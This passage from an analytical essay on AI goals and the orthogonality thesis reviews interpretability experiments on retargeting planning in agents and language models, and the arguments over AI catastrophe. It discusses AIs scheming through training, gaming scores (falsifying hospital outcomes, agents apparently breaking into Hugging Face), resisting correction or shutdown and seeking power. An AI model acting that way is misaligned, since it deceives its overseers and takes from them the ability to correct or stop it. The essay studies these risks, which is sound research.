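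One part of the goal, taking short routes, would be much harder to replace. The network lost 0.1 points for every step during training, so it should favor short routes, and it generally does. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity encoding its plans doesn't reflect how long a route is. The network favors short routes because its search extends routes only a few squares at a time, so a short route usually connects a box to a marked square before a long one does. A developer who wanted the network to favor long routes therefore couldn't find a stored preference and reverse it, although the researchers did use this discovery to make the network take the longer of two routes.

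### Reflexes instead of a plan

Sokoban has only one goal, so it can't show whether an agent has a search that can use many different goals. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, looked for such a search in an agent playing Craftax, a two-dimensional game based partly on Minecraft. Players survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. The agent was a network with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

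Probes of the agent's internal activity predicted very accurately which intermediate goals it would pursue. But probes given only the agent's observations did just as well, because its surroundings and possessions usually made the best next action obvious. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the agent stored a goal that researchers could edit. When the researchers altered its internal activity in the directions the probes had learned, the agent didn't pursue other goals.

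Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each copy for one task, such as killing cows. They then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, made the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

Learning each new goal therefore took only 5% as many steps as the original training. But most of these goals were things the agent had already been rewarded for doing once, and the others were useful for getting around. *Searching for Goals* suggests that the transplants strengthened existing reflexes, making the agent quicker to attack any cow it saw, but did not redirect any long-range planning. Different goals seemed to have their own sets of weights, and the researchers found no common set that they could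 redirect to an arbitrary goal.

The probes' failure doesn't prove that the agent had no plans, because they could detect only information that the network represents in a simple form. But the agent fits Shah's expectations better than Wentworth's, because it had learned a lot about a fairly varied world, apparently without developing a search that anyone could retarget.

### Replacing a planned rhyme

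Language models have much broader skills than game-playing networks, and they could in principle write without planning, since they produce text one word or part of a word at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans when it writes poetry. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns of activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit" instead.

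They also took 25 poems at random and injected the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line. The model ended its next line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually wrote a new line that led up to the word, rather than adding the word to the end of the line it would have written anyway. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The model's skill at writing towards an ending therefore still worked when somebody else chose the ending.

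The model wrote a reasonable line, but "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". The injection had bypassed the step that chooses a word for its rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their tools missed the others or because the model doesn't always plan.

Researchers have since tried simpler methods on models whose weights are public. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) took a model's average activity at the end of lines with one rhyme and subtracted it from the average for another rhyme. They then added a multiple of the difference at a single point near the end of a new line. Across 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the altered models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the unaltered ones rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme changed too. One model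 replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

This looks like successful retargeting, but the result depends on where the edit is made. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied a model's activity from a poem with one rhyme into the same position in a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activity at the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, though this figure comes from only five pairs of poems and has a plausible range of 48% to 78%. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, copying at the line break did almost nothing, although a probe could detect the coming rhyme there. To redirect the rhyme in those models, they had to copy the activity at the last word of the first line.

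Changing a model's activity at that word is much like giving it a different word to rhyme with, just as the maze edit was much like moving the cheese. So Maar and colleagues may often have changed what a model was responding to rather than a plan it had already made. Ma and Rui's results also show a difficulty with the first two steps of Wentworth's method, because a tool may find information that the system contains but doesn't use.

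Small models may not plan a rhyme much before they write it. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) experimented on two models with about 1 billion and 2 billion parameters and found that edits worked best at the very end of the prompt, just before the model chose the rhyming word. Edits there could raise the probability of a target word from almost zero to nearly 50%. In a later correction, Jacopin reported that edits at the line break had no effect in either model.

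*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. By this standard, Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters planned over very short distances. For instance, the largest wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant". Strengthening the representation of the planned word also helped smaller models choose "an" when they would otherwise have chosen wrongly. The models seldom planned a whole line of verse, but planning became more common as they got larger, so the largest current models may plan more than these results suggest.

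In Wentworth's terms, these experiments all concern inner calls. Claude wrote a second line because it had been asked for a couplet, and it was still answering that request after the injection. The experiments didn't locate whatever leads a model to answer requests in the first place, which is closer to the outermost call. Research on emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning can change that kind of broad conduct, but fine-tuning does this through further training rather than by finding a target and replacing it.

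### What entanglement leaves of the plan

If an AI's goal, search and heuristics can be cleanly separated, retargeting can do everything Wentworth hoped. The AI plans as well as before, and switching its goal only requires finding the right part and changing it. Developers could try to build such an AI on purpose. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that some designs learn a model of the world and a separate estimate of how good each thing in it is, and that developers could set those estimates by hand.

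Alternatively, the target may be cleanly replaceable while some of the heuristics still suit the old goal. The travel agency's AI might have learned to ask for reviews on the first evening, before customers have found anything to complain about, which is useless for providing good holidays. More seriously, it might still generate mostly plans for getting high ratings, then pick the one that includes the best holiday. The AI would be aligned but weaker, and whether that is good enough depends on how strong its rivals are, which Xu and Kokotajlo disagreed about.

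The AI might learn new heuristics, but that requires feedback. If developers can measure a goal, they can often train an AI for it directly. Retargeting would be most useful for goals they can't measure, such as human values, but an AI would also have the most trouble replacing its lost heuristics for those goals. Wentworth suggests changing the target repeatedly during training, starting when the search is only partly formed. The heuristics might then develop around the right goal. But if the training reward stayed the same, training would keep reinforcing whatever scored well under the old goal and might gradually undo the change.

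With more entanglement, developers might be able to see the search's target but not change it without ruining the search. Another commenter proposed checking the target during training and restarting, with adjustments, whenever it was wrong. Suppose the target becomes visible a tenth of the way through training and is right in one run out of ten. On average, developers would abandon nine runs and finish the tenth, using as much computing power as 1.9 full runs.

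This depends on reading the target correctly. Suppose 20 of 200 runs have the right goal, and the tools approve all 20 but also approve one in 20 of the other 180. They would then approve 9 AIs with a wrong goal, nearly a third of all those approved. The goal would also have to stay the same for the remaining nine-tenths of training.

Restarting training can still produce a capable AI with the new goal, if training can instill that goal at all. A failure to retarget a trained AI is therefore evidence that its goal is hard to change after training, but it provides little evidence about which goals a capable AI could have had from the start.

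Finally, an AI might have no distinct search, only a very large collection of learned reactions. Developers would then have no target to read or replace. They could still change what the AI does by training it further, as the researchers did with the Craftax agent, but they would have to retrain it for each new goal.

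## What does each reading imply for arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe?

If developers can't easily change an AI's goal after training, it matters a great deal which goal training gives it. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe usually depend on that goal being a bad one. In outline, they make these claims:

- A highly intelligent AI needn't have good goals.
- Training might give such an AI bad goals.
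- An AI with bad goals could be capable enough to do enormous harm.

The claim about intelligence depends on only part of the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form covers every tractable goal, but this claim requires just one possible agent that is brilliant and doesn't care about people. The claim about training concerns what developers' methods are likely to produce, which the weak form doesn't cover. The strong form would support the claim about capability, because it implies that an agent with a bad goal would have no special handicap. But that claim could also be true without the strong form if the handicap were small enough.

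Yudkowsky says the thesis matters because two practical claims depend on it. One is that people could build a nice AI, and the other is that they could try and fail, and the AI wouldn't then decide to be nice anyway. The thesis is a reason for hope as well as fear because, if capable agents could have only a few goals, nice ones might not be among them.

### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a common move from the modest claim that almost any motives could accompany high intelligence to the bold claim that the two are almost unrelated. The bold claim would imply that an AI would almost certainly be incompatible with human survival, because friendly motives are a tiny part of all possible motives.

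To get from the modest claim to the bold one, a person has to assume that training picks goals more or less at random. A comment under *Orthogonality is expensive* shows how easily people make this jump. It says that only a very weak form of orthogonality is necessary for dangerous AI to be "the default". A very weak form is enough to make dangerous AI possible, but whether it is the default depends on training. (It is hard to say how many people believe the bold claim. When the post's author reworded his poll about the thesis, 10 of 13 people chose answers about theoretical possibility.)

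Goals and intelligence could be closely linked in practice even if every combination were possible. If AIs with human-compatible motives were about as easy to build as any others, most AIs would have such motives, because nearly all developers want them. The link could also favor dangerous goals. The post points out that Bostrom expected simple goals, such as making paperclips, to be easier to build into an AI. It still recommends caution, which seems right, because even an improbable danger can be worth preventing, just as a one-in-fifty chance of collapse is a good reason to close a bridge.

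Some people try to get from possibility to likelihood by counting goals. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize a version that Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming. An AI is scheming if it behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal. Almost any long-term goal could lead an AI to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would lead it to behave well sincerely. Other things being equal, the argument goes, training will therefore produce a schemer. (Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many possible routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously.)

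Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Suppose a network trains on 992 problems that each add two numbers of up to four digits. About 100 million problems remain, and each answer could be any whole number from 0 to 19,998. If training picked at random from all the sets of answers that fit the 992 examples, the network would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. But networks trained on such problems learn to add.

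The result of counting also depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random straight line between two points on a circle. The chance that this line is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle is undefined until someone specifies how to pick the line. The chance is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

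Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post's author thinks counting provides some evidence. A commenter argued that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any way of counting. The author replied that very little of the possible DNA for a creature as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution selected for legs quite easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to make training select for AIs that don't kill people.

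Entanglement matters here because it affects which goals training selects. If an agent's goal and skills develop together, training can't build the skills first and then assign a goal at random. It will favor goals that help the agent learn or that fit what it has already learned. This weakens counting arguments, but it doesn't show that the favored goals are good.

### Two notions of intelligence

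Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They think an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, meaning it would have to outperform people at practically everything. But the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given goal. An AI with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, while one with only instrumental intelligence might never become dangerous. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but poses no threat, because it has no information about anything except the board.

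Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved AlphaGo that realizes it could win by bribing its opponent, and that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They ask why an AI capable of these thoughts would never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to draw any line between the thoughts it can have and the thoughts it can't.

Häggström (2021) answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an AI can consider a thought without accepting it. Greater intelligence doesn't make anyone more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, an AI for which "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go" will conclude that killing everyone isn't bad in itself.

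Reflection needn't change the AI's goal either. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should care about ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and in most situations keeping its present goal will lead to more. Häggström describes an exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer switches goals, and promises 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then switch, because that would lead to more paperclips.

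This is convincing for an agent that judges everything by one definite final goal, although Häggström leaves open what would happen if there were objective moral truths. But an entangled agent might have no such goal. Its aims could be spread over thousands of habits learned in different situations, and reflection might reveal conflicts between them that it could resolve in several ways. Häggström suspects that people are somewhat like this, and that they try out different goals because they can't see clearly what their final goals are.

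Entanglement therefore makes it more plausible that an AI would revise its goals on reflection. But it would have to revise them using its other values, which came from the same training. A person who has learned both loyalty to a gang and a dislike of cruelty may leave the gang or get used to the cruelty.

The charge that the argument uses two senses of "intelligence" weakens it less than it seems to, because the argument can rely on a single ability, which is predicting and planning well across the whole world instead of on a Go board. An AI with that ability could understand ethics well and still not act on it, much as a con artist understands honesty. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and deny only that this would be superintelligence escaping control.

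### Where the two readings lead

Under the cost reading, a highly intelligent AI still needn't have good goals, since agents that cost more to build are still possible. Whether an AI with bad goals could do great harm depends on how large the penalty for unusual goals is and who bears it. Somebody who sets out to build an AI with a strange goal may need extra computing power, but somebody who gives a new goal to a model that already has the relevant skills may need very little. An AI that acquires a bad goal by accident while learning its skills may have no handicap. Most fears of catastrophe concern such accidents, so the cost reading is less reassuring than it first appears.

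Under the restriction reading, everything depends on which goals remain reachable. Suppose there were 1,000 possible goals, of which ten were good for people, and entanglement put 900 of them out of reach. If all ten good goals were among the 100 left, their share would rise from 1% to 10%. If none were, no amount of care in training would produce a good AI. (As with the random line, the share isn't the probability of getting a good goal. Only a share of zero settles anything.)

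| Kind of goal | On the cost reading | On the restriction reading | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the training data | Cheap | Reachable | Human writing includes human vices |
| Easily measured | Cheap | Reachable | A good score can hide a bad result |
| Power or growth | Cheap if training rewards gaining power | Reachable through such training | Conflict with people over control |
| Good for people | Expensive where results are hard to measure | Perhaps out of reach | Good AIs are too weak, or nobody can build them |

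### Goals learned from people

The most hopeful version of the restriction reading starts from the fact that language models get much of their competence from human writing, in which people explain themselves, keep promises and object to murder. If goals and skills develop together, a model that learns to reason from this writing may also pick up broadly human aims, and might not be able to keep the reasoning without those aims. A commenter under *Orthogonality is expensive* noted that AI would be easier to align if intelligence and goals were tied together, and thought that quirks of current systems might help in this way for at least a few years.

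Belrose and Pope reject the idea that an AI has a "goal slot", a separate part whose contents explain what it does. They think a network learns many heuristics that different situations activate, and that saying it has a goal only summarizes its behavior. They quote *Orthogonality is expensive* on the inefficiency of keeping the goal separate. If they are right, the best way to predict an AI's goals is to look at the behavior in its training data. They put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

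Belrose and Pope argue that even an AI with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it in a dangerous way. Suppose a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many surgical plans, estimates the risk that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one that tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. But Belrose and Pope don't expect it to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery. The part that estimates risk learned from past plans, so there is no reason to expect it to give blackmail an especially good score.

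That seems right for this design, which never learns from what happens after the staff follow a plan. But an AI trained on the results of its actions over several weeks would do badly if its plans only looked good to a flawed scorer. Training would therefore favor plans that actually prevented lawsuits, and some of those might be unpleasant.

What an AI does in new situations may also matter more than whether it has a real goal or only a set of habits. Belrose and Pope say training only has to produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to meet. This is harder if the systems become much more capable, because they will meet situations that nobody could include in their training.

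*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares base their belief in alien AI preferences on an analogy with evolution rather than on testable evidence. The evidence from trained systems is mixed. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay points out that CoinRun agents trained with a few moved coins learned to go for the coin, when they could have learned a bizarre rule that also fitted those levels. Narrow training on bad examples has made language models recommend violence and praise the end of humanity, but those are also human ideas. An AI with the ambitions of an ordinary dictator and far more power would be a catastrophe even if its preferences weren't alien.

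The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends counting arguments in the same discussion. He says they don't imply that networks can't add, because any sensible count gives simpler possibilities more weight. But a simple possibility isn't necessarily a good one, since an instruction to pick any goal at random is also short. And once an AI understands its situation, training can't distinguish between goals, because an AI with any goal can see that it should behave well until training ends. Byrnes accepts that such reasoning was far beyond the CoinRun agents.

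A schemer of this kind would be close to a factored agent, since its skill at helping people would serve an unrelated goal. It would also have to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Byrnes agrees that this takes extra computation, though he thinks the resulting evidence against scheming might be tiny. Strong entanglement would make schemers less likely, because training would favor models that are helpful out of habit over models that work out each time why they should pretend. But a schemer could also save computation by making helpfulness a habit and rarely consulting its real goal.

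Carlsmith objects that Belrose and Pope don't cover all the main arguments for scheming, because they discuss only arguments that leave out the path training takes. A model might, for example, pick up an odd aim early in training and keep it because nothing later conflicts with it. A 0.1% estimate of the chance of scheming therefore seems too low, especially as refuting one argument for scheming isn't evidence that it won't happen.

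### Goals that come with a score

An AI can practise pursuing a goal if it can measure its progress, so good heuristics for such goals should be relatively easy to learn. Both readings therefore suggest that many of the most capable AIs will aim at something like profit, passed tests or closed complaints.

None of these goals sounds sinister, but an AI could still do harm in pursuing one. If a hospital trained an AI to reduce its recorded deaths, the AI could improve treatment, or it could send dying patients home. A more capable AI would find more ways to improve the figures, and people might find it harder to notice which ones it was using. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently focused on the scoring, which fits this pattern, although one incident doesn't show how common the pattern is.

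Falsified hospital records would be a scandal but not a global catastrophe. The AI could probably cause a catastrophe only if it controlled many important institutions and had a reason to resist correction. Wanting good scores can give it that reason, because people who discover the deception will try to change the scoring or turn the AI off, and the AI would score better if it had enough power to stop them.

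### Power and growth

Power could also become something an AI wants for its own sake. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* thought power-seeking would be the easy goal for game-playing agents, and expected alignment to get harder if developers began training AIs on long-term games.

This could happen through entanglement. In most long strategy games, players do better if they control more territory and have more money. An agent could work out in every match why resources are useful, but it would save computation by learning the rule "get more resources". It might then keep following the rule when resources no longer helped. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

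A factored agent would stop seeking power once power no longer served its goal, but an entangled agent might continue. In this case, entanglement makes a catastrophe more likely. Competition might also favor AIs that pursue growth for its own sake.

Collecting keys in a simple game is very different from taking over a government, and an agent that learned to seize territory on a map might never try to seize real offices and banks. Developers could also include training tasks in which agents that take more than they need do worse. Adding this kind of variety to training corrected the CoinRun agents more easily than the maze agents. Developers of agents that run businesses or plan military operations may not want to discourage power-seeking much, because they will often want the agents to seek power.

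### Goals that are good for people

Progress toward "help people live good lives" is hard to measure, so an AI may find it harder to develop good heuristics for this goal than for making money. On the cost reading, developers could still build an AI with this goal, but it might be less capable than its rivals. They could also try to give the goal to an AI that is already capable, but its heuristics might still suit its old goal.

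Yudkowsky attributes a worse possibility to Christiano, which is that human-friendly goals may not stay stable in an AI that can check its own retraining only when its goals are about its sensory data. Yudkowsky isn't sure he is quoting Christiano correctly, and says this wasn't Christiano's main expectation.

Suppose an AI that cares about patients' health retrains part of itself to plan faster. It checks the new part's choices against what it can observe, such as test results and what patients say. If the new part cares only about those observations, it may pass every check. Even if each retraining had a 1% chance of replacing the goal this way, the original goal would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. An AI that cared only about its observations from the start would have much less trouble, because it could check directly for what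 it wanted.

The AI might see the danger and decline to retrain itself. Yudkowsky says that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he didn't want anyone to be murdered. But an AI that refused every upgrade could fall behind others that accepted them. An AI might also find safer ways to check its successors. Nobody has shown that such checks are impossible, so Christiano's suggestion remains a conjecture. If the suggestion is true, entanglement excludes the goals people most want an AI to have and leaves many of the dangerous ones.

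Entanglement would remove the need to align AI only if every goal a capable AI could end up with were a good one. Wei Dai made a similar point in reply to Taylor's obliqueness thesis. He thinks alignment is as important as ever as long as mature superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those values match ours or what ours should be.

Taylor disagreed. If intelligence changes values as much as she expects, people have less influence over the outcome, and what they can influence will no longer resemble human values. She thinks people cannot align a superintelligence with the values they already have. She would rather work out what is likely to happen and think about more modest increases in intelligence, such as people using neural networks to think better. Dai replied that he doesn't know how anyone could rule out the alternatives confidently enough to stop trying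 to influence the distant future. He would prefer to keep options open, perhaps by pausing AI development.

Dai's caution seems justified, because the arguments for entanglement show little about how far values must change. If Taylor were right that existing human values can't be built into a superintelligence, better training methods wouldn't solve the problem. People who wanted those values to keep determining what happens would then have to decide whether to build one at all.
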